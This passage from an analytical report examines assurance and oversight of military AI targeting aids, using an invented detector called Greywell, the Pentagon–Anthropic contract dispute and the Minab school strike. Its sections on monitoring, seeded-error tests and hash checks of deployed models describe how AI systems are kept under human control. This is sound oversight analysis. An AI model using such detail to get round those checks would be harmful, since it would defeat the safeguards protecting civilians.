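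Safety officers are a useful comparison because their system has had decades to develop. A flying squadron's safety officer collects reports of hazards and near misses, can go directly to the commander, and sends lessons to a central office that shares them with other squadrons. US forces keep some statements to safety investigators separate from disciplinary cases so that pilots can admit mistakes. After the Nimrod disaster, Britain created a military aviation regulator that is separate from the commands that fly the aircraft and can withdraw approvals. The governance chapter of JSP 936 does not name a similar regulator for AI.

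Near-miss reporting may be the most valuable practice to copy. At 100 nominations a day, with 2% wrong and 80% of those caught, the corps's reviewers reject about 48 wrong nominations a month. At present, these near misses are probably only logged. An officer who read all 48 might find that six were tractors, and could warn the brigade and the developers before reviewers missed one.

An AI officer's job differs from a safety officer's in two ways. A crash is hard to overlook, but an attack based on a wrong nomination may look like a success, marked on the map as a destroyed "launcher". The AI officer therefore can't wait for accident reports and has to look for problems by planting errors and investigating a sample of strikes. Commanders also have a more obvious reason to listen to safety officers, who mainly protect the unit's own people and equipment, than to an AI officer, who will often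 be speaking for civilians whom nobody in the unit has met.

If a corps had 40 units using Greywell and one officer in each spent a day a week on this job, the work would take the equivalent of eight full-time people. A corps could spare that many, but the Pentagon couldn't fill ten posts for the whole department. Part-time officers could run seeded-error trials and read rejection logs after a short course, but they would need a specialist to call when the problem lay in the model or its data.

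### Judging the designs

Four tests show whether a post can change what happens in practice. **Independence** means that the holder can report an unwelcome finding without depending on the people it embarrasses. **Access to evidence** means that the holder can see the raw results, logs and files, including classified ones. **Power to stop** means that the holder can take a system or one of its uses out of service. **Reach** means that the holder can do all this in a unit at war. The ratings below are judgements based on each post's published duties.

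| Design | Independence | Access to evidence | Power to stop | Reach into units at war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK ethics manager | Low: works within the project | High during development | None stated | Low after handover |
| UK Responsible AI Senior Officer | Medium: senior, but belongs to the organisation that wants the tool | Medium: depends on reports from others | Unclear | Low: does not direct operational use |
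| UK ethics panel | Fairly high: includes outside critics | Low: sees policies and selected cases | None | None |
| US responsible AI team | Low: the same office promotes adoption | Medium: its tools don't reach all classified networks | None stated | Low: the services carry out the work |
| US operational test office | High: answers to Congress as well as the secretary | High for the programmes it oversees, but with half the staff | Can delay full production of major systems | Low |
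| Japanese review | Medium: inside the ministry | High for the project under review | Yes, before development | None |
| Unit officer | Low if the commander writes the appraisal | High: sees the logs and the reviewers | Only what the commander grants | High |

The most independent designs have the least reach, because an outside panel or test office gets its independence from its distance from the unit. A single post is therefore unlikely to provide both. A force can do better by connecting someone who sees the problem with someone who doesn't depend on the commander.

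The sergeant's question about the barracks shows why speed matters. The false records could put one more wrong nomination before the commander each day until someone acts. A unit officer who could suspend buildings the same day would limit the total to about one wrong nomination. If the question were left until the next annual statement, on average six months away, the total would be about 180.

Suspending buildings as a target type would remove about 40 nominations a day, most of them correct, and a nervous officer might do it often. Commanders will reasonably resist giving a captain a veto over a campaign. A narrower power would meet most of that objection. The officer could suspend one kind of target for 48 hours, and the corps commander could lift the suspension at any time by giving written reasons. Those reasons would go the same day to the official who approved Greywell's use, so the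 commander would keep control of the battle but could not ignore the warning privately.

The officer's independence depends on personnel rules. Someone outside the corps should write the officer's appraisal, and the officer needs a second line of reporting to the Responsible AI Senior Officer that doesn't pass through the chief of targeting. An exercise can show whether this works. Testers give one unit officer evidence of a serious flaw, ask the corps commander to act as if they badly want to keep going, and time how long the bad nominations take to stop. If the approving official hears about the flaw only at the debrief, the second line of reporting has failed.

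## Obtaining assurance from suppliers, allies and other states

A unit officer who finds that Greywell keeps mistaking irrigation pipes for launchers can suspend part of its output but can't repair the model. Only the supplier knows what went into the training data and can retrain the detector. Suppliers therefore hold much of the evidence an army needs, as do allies who bought from them.

### What the buyer cannot see

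If Greywell's supplier trained the detector without any pictures of farm machinery, the finished product won't show it. The supplier's internal tests are also hard to judge, because a reported accuracy of 98% may leave out the versions that failed or the kinds of picture that the testers dropped.

Assurance is even harder to obtain for updates. A lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, produced an unusually detailed account of how a commercial model reaches military users. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

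Suppose the old and new versions of Greywell's detector each get 20 of 1,000 test cases wrong, but have only five of those errors in common. The error rate is unchanged, yet 15 of the new version's errors are ones that reviewers haven't learned to look for. A buyer who receives only the error rate can't know this, so testers need the result for each case.

The supplier can't see much of the buyer's side either. Anthropic can't read users' prompts on the Pentagon's systems, or access, alter or shut down a model deployed there. The department and outside cloud providers test each new version before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. These restrictions protect military secrets, but they also mean the developers learn of a fault found in use only if someone on the military side reports it.

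The buyer's own tests fill part of the gap, but they will reveal the problem with irrigation pipes only if a tester thought to include them. A tester who had the training data could have checked it for missing cases.

### What a contract can demand

Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence must have the same confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds. The table sets the directive's clauses beside invented terms that the corps might want for Greywell.

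| Need | What JSP 936 provides | Possible term for Greywell |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Suppliers must demonstrate their competence; someone must document where all training and test data came from | A list of picture sources by season, sensor and country, with every known weakness |
| Access | Contracts should consider access to data, algorithms and models | Cleared testers see the raw results and the labelled test pictures |
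| Notice of changes | No supplier clause, although teams must retest old and new behaviour after an update | Sixty days' notice, and the old version stays available until the corps accepts the new one |
| Right to test | No supplier clause, although a separate team must verify the model | The corps may run its own cases, including hostile ones, and need not share them |
| Support through life | Contracts should consider it, along with who owns the data, models and tests | Urgent repairs within a week; the corps receives the files if the company closes |

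The corps should insist most on the terms that the supplier chapter leaves out. Suppose the company releases a new detector every 12 weeks and withdraws the old one the same day. If the corps needs six weeks to test each version, it will spend half the year either without Greywell or with an untested model. The retesting rule is only practical if the contract requires the company to keep the old version running while the corps tests the new one.

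The provenance clause is the hardest to satisfy. A company that trained an image detector on 200,000 labelled pictures could list them all, but one that trained a language model on a large part of the internet can't document every page, so a literal reading would exclude most of the large models that armed forces want. The directive concedes that the ministry can't assure commercial software to the same degree as bespoke software. Suppliers of commercial software must instead give a compelling argument that third-party components have not undermined confidence in the product. I expect suppliers of most language models to offer such an argument without a complete list.

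A defence ministry can also secure only the contract terms a supplier will accept, and it may be a minor customer for a company with hundreds of millions of users. JSP 936 tells teams to expect this and to build up their own assurance capability where the supplier's evidence falls short. If a supplier still refuses to explain its data, the corps can narrow its use of the system or buy elsewhere.

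Foreign suppliers bring a further risk because their governments can restrict exports. The directive therefore calls for an assessment of export controls on data as well as algorithms and models. Such controls might leave Britain unable to retrain Greywell during a war, even if it owned a working copy.

### The "any lawful use" clause and the Anthropic dispute

On 9 January 2026, as part of the new US AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A supplier that signs such a contract can't forbid any use the law allows.

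Anthropic's terms forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had worked under both limits, and during that time it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept these two.

Anthropic's stated reasons for the limits were partly technical. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Chief executive Dario Amodei told the department that the limits came from knowledge of how the models behave, and that the company was not second-guessing military operations. But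 Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its deeply held values, a moral reason that doesn't depend on how well the model works.

The Pentagon's main reason for rejecting Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude was that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael added that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in a military operation. In December 2025, he said, the company told him that the department would have to call it in real time for an exception to a limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational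 decisions. He had also confirmed to the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws, with conflicting results.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found no basis for believing that Anthropic would do so. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge held that the designation unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

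The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. This case depended on a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law requires no bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude by training each new version, and reasoned that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

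On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case.

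The Pentagon has replaced Claude. Its order in early March allowed 180 days for the change, but Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was still under way on 11 September. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that the department had stopped using the company's tools, including in Maven. Reuters' *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* (2026) reported that seven other AI companies had agreed in May to put their products on classified networks. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility and then added limits on surveillance, which moved its terms back towards Anthropic's.

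### Are a supplier's limits a safeguard?

A supplier can limit how its product is used without taking command from the buyer, if the limit rests on what the supplier knows about the product. A crane manufacturer does this when it sets a ten-tonne load limit. Anthropic's doubts about Claude's reliability in autonomous warfare are based on such knowledge, and a buyer would be foolish to ignore them. A ban on mass surveillance is different because Claude might do that job very well, and the objection is to what the state would be doing.

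Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues against such limits in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical tool leaves commanders uncertain whether the tool will be available when they need it. This objection is strong against any arrangement that requires an officer to telephone a company during an operation, but weaker against a written limit that both sides know beforehand, since commanders can plan around it.

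Both limits also offered weak protection. The California court found that they were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not directly see how the department used its model, so it couldn't have detected or stopped a breach.

The limits would also have done little for the farmer. Maven's language functions ran on Claude with both limits in place, because a person still approved each attack. The corps could give its reviewers two minutes per nomination without breaking either limit. The most publicised supplier safeguard in military AI therefore barely restricts decision support.

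A workable contract could treat reliability limits and moral limits separately. For a reliability limit, the supplier states its evidence for the limit, and the buyer can lift it by passing an agreed test. Moral limits belong mainly in legislation, where voters can change them, although a company remains free not to sell. No exception should depend on a call during an operation. A contract clause allowing "any lawful use" restrains only the supplier. The product may still be unfit for some lawful uses, so the commander has to stay within the tested conditions.

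The penalty may affect assurance more than the limits do. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier in that position has a reason to keep quiet about its model's weaknesses, which the corps needs to know about. The majority's worry is also real, since an army that relies on one company for every new version depends on that company's goodwill. But this dependence arises with every supplier of such models, so blacklisting one doesn't remove it. Independent tests and a second supplier would reduce it.

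### When an ally's AI feeds the decision

In a coalition, a British commander may receive a target nomination from a model that Britain has never tested. When Britain adopts foreign AI, the UK Ministry of Defence requires a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance, and the Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that the AI meets British policy. For AI that Britain shares, the officer only "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner's use will comply.

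The weaker wording for exports is realistic, because Britain can't supervise an ally's headquarters. But it leaves a gap, because an ally could take a detector that Britain tested over temperate farmland and use it in a desert.

The directive recognises that partners may share AI outputs as well as software, so an incoming nomination arguably needs the same assurance as an imported model. In The Cove's example, the Australian commander had 90 seconds, which is too short to prepare a statement. The work therefore has to be done in peacetime and produce a list of the allied outputs each unit may use and the purposes it may use them for.

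Allies can also disagree about the law. The United States considers it lawful to attack some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil wells, but many of its allies don't. If American analysts labelled a model's training images, the model might mark an oil well as a military objective, and an allied officer would see only the label. The officer might then adopt the American legal position without realising it.

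Different error limits cause problems even when allies follow the same law. Greywell's top 100 nominations each day contain about two wrong ones. Suppose an ally sends another 50 a day, of which 5% are wrong. The daily total of wrong nominations rises to about 4.5, and more than half of them come from the ally, which supplies a third of the list. If reviewers catch 80%, about 27 wrong nominations get past them in 30 days, when the limit is 12.

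Agreement between allies can also be misleading. The United States, NATO and Poland have all bought the Maven Smart System, so two national headquarters could mistakenly report the same launcher because they used the same model.

The corps could add three entries to the handover record for anything one nation's forces pass to another's: the model and its version, the definition of a lawful target used to assign the label, and any use that the sending nation forbids. The commander who orders the attack would then make a new decision under their own national law. This will slow some attacks, and an ally under fire may resent the delay. Agreeing on the entries beforehand would avoid most of it.

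A common certificate would help with the technical part of assurance, but it couldn't settle legal questions such as whether an oil well is a lawful target. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, created in 2022 to guide the alliance's responsible use of AI, has been writing one, but it is unclear whether the board has finished. Allies should see the finished text before they write it into a contract. To be useful to the corps, a certificate would have to state the version and conditions tested, and lapse when the supplier replaced the model.

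### What states have asked of one another

Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023. Its Global Commission, a body of experts, published *Responsible by Design* in 2025. The report recommends that states build responsibility in from the start, match governance to risk, and maintain oversight and accountability throughout a system's life.

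The 2026 summit in Spain produced a more practical document. In *Pathways to Action*, REAIM invites states to:

- write testing requirements into procurement, and tie each system to the uses for which someone has tested it
- ensure that decision-support systems support human judgement and don't replace it, taking account of training and fatigue
- train operators and commanders before they use a system
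- keep audit trails and report incidents
- share their policies and their methods for legal review and risk assessment, where national security permits

A ministry could act on most of this list. The clause about tested uses would by itself rule out Greywell's drift from planned attacks to troops under fire. But the document gives no error rate, review time or deadline, and it warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for assuring it.

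According to press reports, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the document, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea. The United States and China did not endorse it, so its promises don't cover the two largest military powers.

The UN General Assembly has adopted two resolutions on military AI in general, in addition to one on nuclear command. The 2024 resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The ICRC also responded, with a submission in April 2025. The 2025 resolution continued the discussion with informal exchanges in Geneva.

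None of these texts is binding. The Commission's text is advice, the summit document uses the word "invites", and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. States are still bound by the Geneva Conventions, customary law and, if they are parties to it, Additional Protocol I, which includes a duty of legal review. For the corps, the supplier's contract may be the most enforceable document, because a court can order a company to hand over test results.

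### Showing the evidence without giving away secrets

The ministry's directive requires defence to be ethical and to be seen to be ethical, with as much transparency as security allows. Security does limit what the corps can disclose. If it published that Greywell misses launchers under snow-covered netting, the enemy would use such netting to hide them. Test pictures also reveal what the sensors can see, and British rules require a model trained on classified data to be classified at least as highly as that data.

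Much of the evidence is less sensitive than that. A ministry could publish how many AI uses it has approved, refused and suspended, how often reviewers reject a nomination, and whether anyone outside the project checked the tests. An enemy would learn little from yearly totals. The terms of supply contracts can often be published too, but the records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) became public only because The Intercept sued for them.

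Allies can go further with a sealed test. The ally writes 500 cases and brings them to a secure room, where Greywell's owners run them in front of an observer. Only the number of errors leaves the room. Ten errors would give an error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. That is enough to expose a claimed rate of 0.5% as false without revealing which pictures the detector got wrong.

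The observer also needs to know that the tested model is the one deployed. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, can help because even a slight change to the file produces a different code. The observer can compare the hashes of the tested and deployed models without receiving either model. A ministry could likewise publish the hash of an assurance case on the day it approves the case. If a strike went wrong a year later, investigators could check that nobody had rewritten the document, but they would still have to find out whether it had been true.

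Rivals are much harder to convince. Software is easy to copy and hide, so a state could show an inspector a well-tested model and run a different one elsewhere. States that distrust each other can still exchange policies and set up crisis lines, as the summit document suggests. Neither measure would prove that a particular headquarters reviews its targets properly, but a crisis line might give one side time to explain a mistaken attack before the other responds.

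## Monitoring in operations and learning from a strike that went wrong

Tests, certificates and contracts describe a system as it was at an earlier time. The weather then changes, the enemy adapts, reviewers tire and records go out of date. A headquarters uses monitoring to learn when its evidence no longer applies. If monitoring fails and people die, investigators have to find out why.

### What to watch

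In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence gives teams two main monitoring duties. They must watch the operational environment to make sure the system stays inside its operational design domain, and they must check that the AI's performance remains acceptable. Each team decides how often to do this. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, a subject expert should also check its output.

For Greywell, the corps might use these warning signs, all of them invented.

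| What to watch | Warning sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | More than 5% of images show snow or smoke, or come from an untested sensor | The test results no longer apply |
| Errors | Four or more wrong in a monthly sample of 50 investigated nominations | The enemy has adapted, or an update has gone wrong |
| Overrides | The share of nominations that reviewers refuse doubles or halves in a month | Either the software or the reviewers have changed |
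| Time per review | The median falls below 15 minutes | Reviewers no longer do the check that testers measured |
| Age of source data | The latest image of a target is older than the limit for its type | The site may have a new use |
| Harm reported from outside | A credible report matches the place and time of an attack | Someone approved a wrong target |

Monitoring the conditions a system operates in gives the earliest warning, because the corps doesn't have to wait for mistakes to surface. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from a 2024 news report on Maven. The system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old, but weather still affects sensors. The software's own confidence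 ratings may give no warning that its accuracy is poor. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting AI was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence.

A sample of investigated nominations detects large changes much better than small ones. If Greywell's error rate stays at 2%, a monthly sample of 50 will reach the alarm threshold of four errors in only about 2% of months, so false alarms are rare. If the rate jumps to 10%, the sample will reach the threshold in 75% of months. If the rate doubles to 4%, it will do so in only 14% of months. The corps should therefore also add up its results over half a year to detect smaller increases.

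Refusal rates are harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers refuse 12% of nominations in the first month and 4% in the sixth. Greywell may have improved, or the reviewers may be checking less carefully. Planted errors can distinguish the two explanations. If reviewers still catch about 80% of them, the software has probably improved, but if they catch only 40%, the reviewers are checking less carefully.

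Reports from outside the corps can reveal errors that everyone inside it shares. JSP 936 requires "clearly signposted avenues for redress" where AI may affect people's well-being, but a farmer's family in another country can't use a form on an internal network. The corps needs a public address for such reports and an officer outside the targeting cell to compare each one with the record of attacks.

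### Halting without leaving errors behind

When JSP 936 requires a halt, teams must carry it out "in a safe manner", which involves more than closing the program. If the corps suspends Greywell at noon, 30 targets nominated that morning may already be with the units that will attack them. Someone has to recall those nominations and warn the brigade and the joint headquarters, which use the same detector.

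The corps also needs a way to keep working during a halt, so it should keep a few people in practice at finding targets without Greywell. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain the warning away.

### A log that lets a stranger reconstruct the decision

Besides the record of input data, British rules require version control over all data that influence the AI's output. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator also needs to know what people did next. A useful log would hold:

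- the version and settings of the model, and the version of every database it drew on
- each source, with the date of the last actual observation of the target
- the screen as the reviewer saw it, with its ranking, confidence and warnings
- which files the reviewer opened, how long the review took, and the reason for the decision
- who else advised or approved, and what information each of them had
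- the order, the weapon, the result and any later correction

Each entry must show the date of the last observation separately from the date of the last review. If an officer confirms an old entry every year without looking at a new picture, the review date makes the entry seem current.

The corps can easily test its log once a week by asking an officer to explain, from the log alone, why the commander approved an attack in which the officer took no part. Whatever the officer has to ask about is missing from the log. The corps should keep these records for as long as the target stays in the database, since an error can remain there for years before anyone acts on it.

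### The strike on Minab

Such an error appears to have led to the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war with Iran.

- **Before 2020.** The Shajareh Tayyebeh school building once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in Minab. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, found that a wall between the two went up between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019.
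- **28 February 2026.** War began in the morning, and the school told families to collect their children. Many parents had half an hour or less. At least two missiles hit shortly after 11:15, the second within about a minute of the first, according to a teacher quoted by Airwars (2026). Some reports describe three strikes.
- **March.** President Trump blamed Iran, as AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported. On 11 March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary US inquiry had found the United States responsible. A general from outside US Central Command then took on an independent investigation.
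- **April.** Central Command received the findings and did not release them.
- **July.** Members of Congress demanded publication, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.
- **September.** A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Days later, Bloomberg published an account of the Pentagon's inquiry.
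- **October.** The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon appears not to have released it by early December.

Reported deaths mostly range from 156 to 175. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, and state media reported 168. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official total to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Airwars has since identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. The count by name is the most reliable of these figures because other researchers can check each entry.

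### What officials say the inquiry found

Nearly everything public about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the 2019 analyst. The analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late.

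CNN's sources described a different failure. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, they told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible Iranian targets for the sake of "expediency". This account and the first, in which a correction never arrived, could both be true.

Bloomberg's September report added overreliance on AI and staff cuts as causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that report in a newsletter that openly campaigns against the Trump administration, so the details deserve some caution. In Erfan's summary, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or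 inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school.

Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon had cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 across the department, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Livingstone, citing Politico, also reports that Central Command's civilian casualty team went from ten people to one. The cuts didn't create the false record, which was years older, but they removed people who might have caught it. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

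### The part AI played

According to the first detailed account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), AI played almost no role in the strike. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, said that the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

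According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg contradicted this account on one point, reporting that Maven recommended the site as a target. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the software could have recommended a site from an old list that people had compiled. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators examined whether AI was to blame, and that Anthropic's Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that would not show how much the person checked.

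| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The school was in use, and the public could find it online | Established by satellite images, survivors and the school's own website |
| US missiles hit it | Strongly supported, though Washington says only that the strike "correlated" with its attacks nearby |
| Targeting staff used outdated data | Reported consistently, but from unnamed officials |
| Commanders ignored warnings about old data | Reported by CNN from unnamed officials |
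| Maven recommended the site | Reported by Bloomberg; no public document confirms it |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Reported by Bloomberg; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |

Palantir also told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If some staff expected Maven to find such deficiencies, nobody was looking for them. A written requirement would have exposed the misunderstanding before the war, because Palantir would have had to accept the task or the command would have had to assign it to people.

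Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that Central Command had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help if the software checks sources outside the target database, such as commercial maps. But staff could also become more confident that the software will catch whatever they miss. Central Command should plant outdated records among real ones and share within the command how many the software flags.

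### Which check would have caught it

The public accounts describe or imply eight points at which someone could have stopped the attack. The table pairs an assurance step that might have caught the error with one that would have let it pass.

| Check | Might have caught the error | Would have passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Target record | Tracing a sample of analysts' notes to see if they reach the database | Testing AI against answers from the same database |
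| Repeated reviews of the site | Comparing a new image with an old one | Counting completed reviews |
| Vetting of the intelligence | Blocking any target that lacks it | Leaving it optional |
| Maven | Planting stale records and counting the warnings | Measuring how well it recognises vehicles |
| Legal review | Asking when anyone last saw the building | Consulting a list of protected sites that omits the school |
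| Civilian-harm review | A specialist who searches local maps and websites | A policy that creates a team but doesn't staff it |
| Last look, 24 to 48 hours before | Automatic comparison with older images | Looking again at the same outdated file |
| Commander's approval | A file that states the age of its evidence | A rule that a human must approve |

Under US doctrine, vetting the intelligence behind a target is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone did it for the Minab strike. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Ordinary code could block any unvetted target from moving to the next stage, and the log would then record whether vetting was done.

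The last look depended on someone noticing a problem. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who saw an anomaly would normally ask for computer vision to compare the images in detail. But a reviewer with an old file would see nothing odd and have no reason to ask. Running the comparison on every building would remove the need for a reviewer to notice something first.

Several of the methods applied to Greywell missed the corps's empty barracks and could also have missed the school, because neither Greywell's error rate nor its reviewers' catch rate accounts for a false record that everyone trusts.

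### The danger of hindsight

The one relevant note stands out after a disaster, but in 2019 it was a single observation about one building in a country with thousands of possible targets, and most such observations probably turned out not to matter.

A hypothetical example shows how the problem looks before a strike. A command has 3,000 sites on its list, three of which are schools. A new check flags 90% of the schools, but also 5% of the genuine military sites, so about 150 of its roughly 153 flags are false alarms. An officer who has investigated 40 flags and found no schools will start to see the check as a nuisance.

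However, the number of flags is only a partial excuse. If each flag takes an hour to investigate, 22 people could check all of them in one seven-hour day. That is little work for a campaign against a list that took decades to compile. The school's website and social media accounts were also public, so a reviewer could have found them without hindsight.

Hindsight can also distort the remedy. A command that now checks every target for schools may still hit a clinic in a former barracks. The general fault is that a building's use can change without anyone updating its record, so the new check should cover every building whose record is old.

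### The legal findings

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile and damage from an attack next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission therefore found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In news reports that the US "intentionally targeted" the school, the phrase means that the US aimed at the building. The finding of recklessness doesn't require that anyone knew children were inside.

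Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had taken a similar view of the law in March. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and no one had produced evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. The organisation argued that this was a violation even if nobody meant to hit a school, and that the United States owed compensation.

The White House called the UN council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Neither reply addresses the evidence. A better defence would rely on the rule that courts judge commanders by what they could reasonably have known at the time. That rule helps the commanders if the analyst's note never reached them. It helps much less if they ignored warnings that their records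 were out of date, because a person can be reckless about a known risk without knowing which building it will affect.

The public evidence is not enough to tell which account is right for any particular officer. The mission's report is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court applies. But prosecutors could use the report's evidence later.

### What aviation does differently

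Civil aviation has the best-known system for learning from failure. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, investigators look for ways to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame. They send out a preliminary report within 30 days, try to publish a final one within a year, and can issue urgent warnings at any time. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can also report near misses and their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lessons.

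Nothing comparable appears to exist for military AI. No international body collects incident reports, and no common rule sets a deadline for filing them. The published part of JSP 936 sets up no central record of AI failures. The command that carried out an attack, or its ministry, usually decides what others learn about it.

After the Minab strike, Central Command shared very little even with its own side. Within a week, it completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which supported reports that the US had carried out the strike. In the next stage, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts would normally examine all the available intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that Central Command had "locked down" its interviews with those involved, even though commanders still attacking Iran could have used them.

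Under the timetable for aviation accident investigations, a preliminary report would have been due on 30 March, when US forces were still striking targets in Iran. The report would not have had to name anyone. An instruction to recheck every building without a recent image might have prevented another such strike.

CNN's sources gave two reasons for the delay. One said the analysts' review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a leaked assessment by the same agency contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. If the second explanation is right, analysts had learned that an unwelcome finding could end a career. Confidential reporting in aviation is designed to protect people from that risk.

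Armed forces can't copy aviation completely, because an enemy would read their reports. A wrongful attack may also be a crime, so a state can't promise the people involved that no prosecutor will question them. It could still run two inquiries, one to establish the causes and share them within weeks, and another in which prosecutors gather their own evidence for any trial.

### What secrecy hides

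Iran has restricted outside investigators too. AFP could not reach the site, and foreign media need official approval to report there. Outsiders have still named the dead, dated the wall and identified the missile. The remaining questions concern American records. Outsiders don't know whether Maven ranked the school, how long anyone looked at it, whether the optional vetting took place, or who received the warnings about old data. Amnesty International USA noted that even Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

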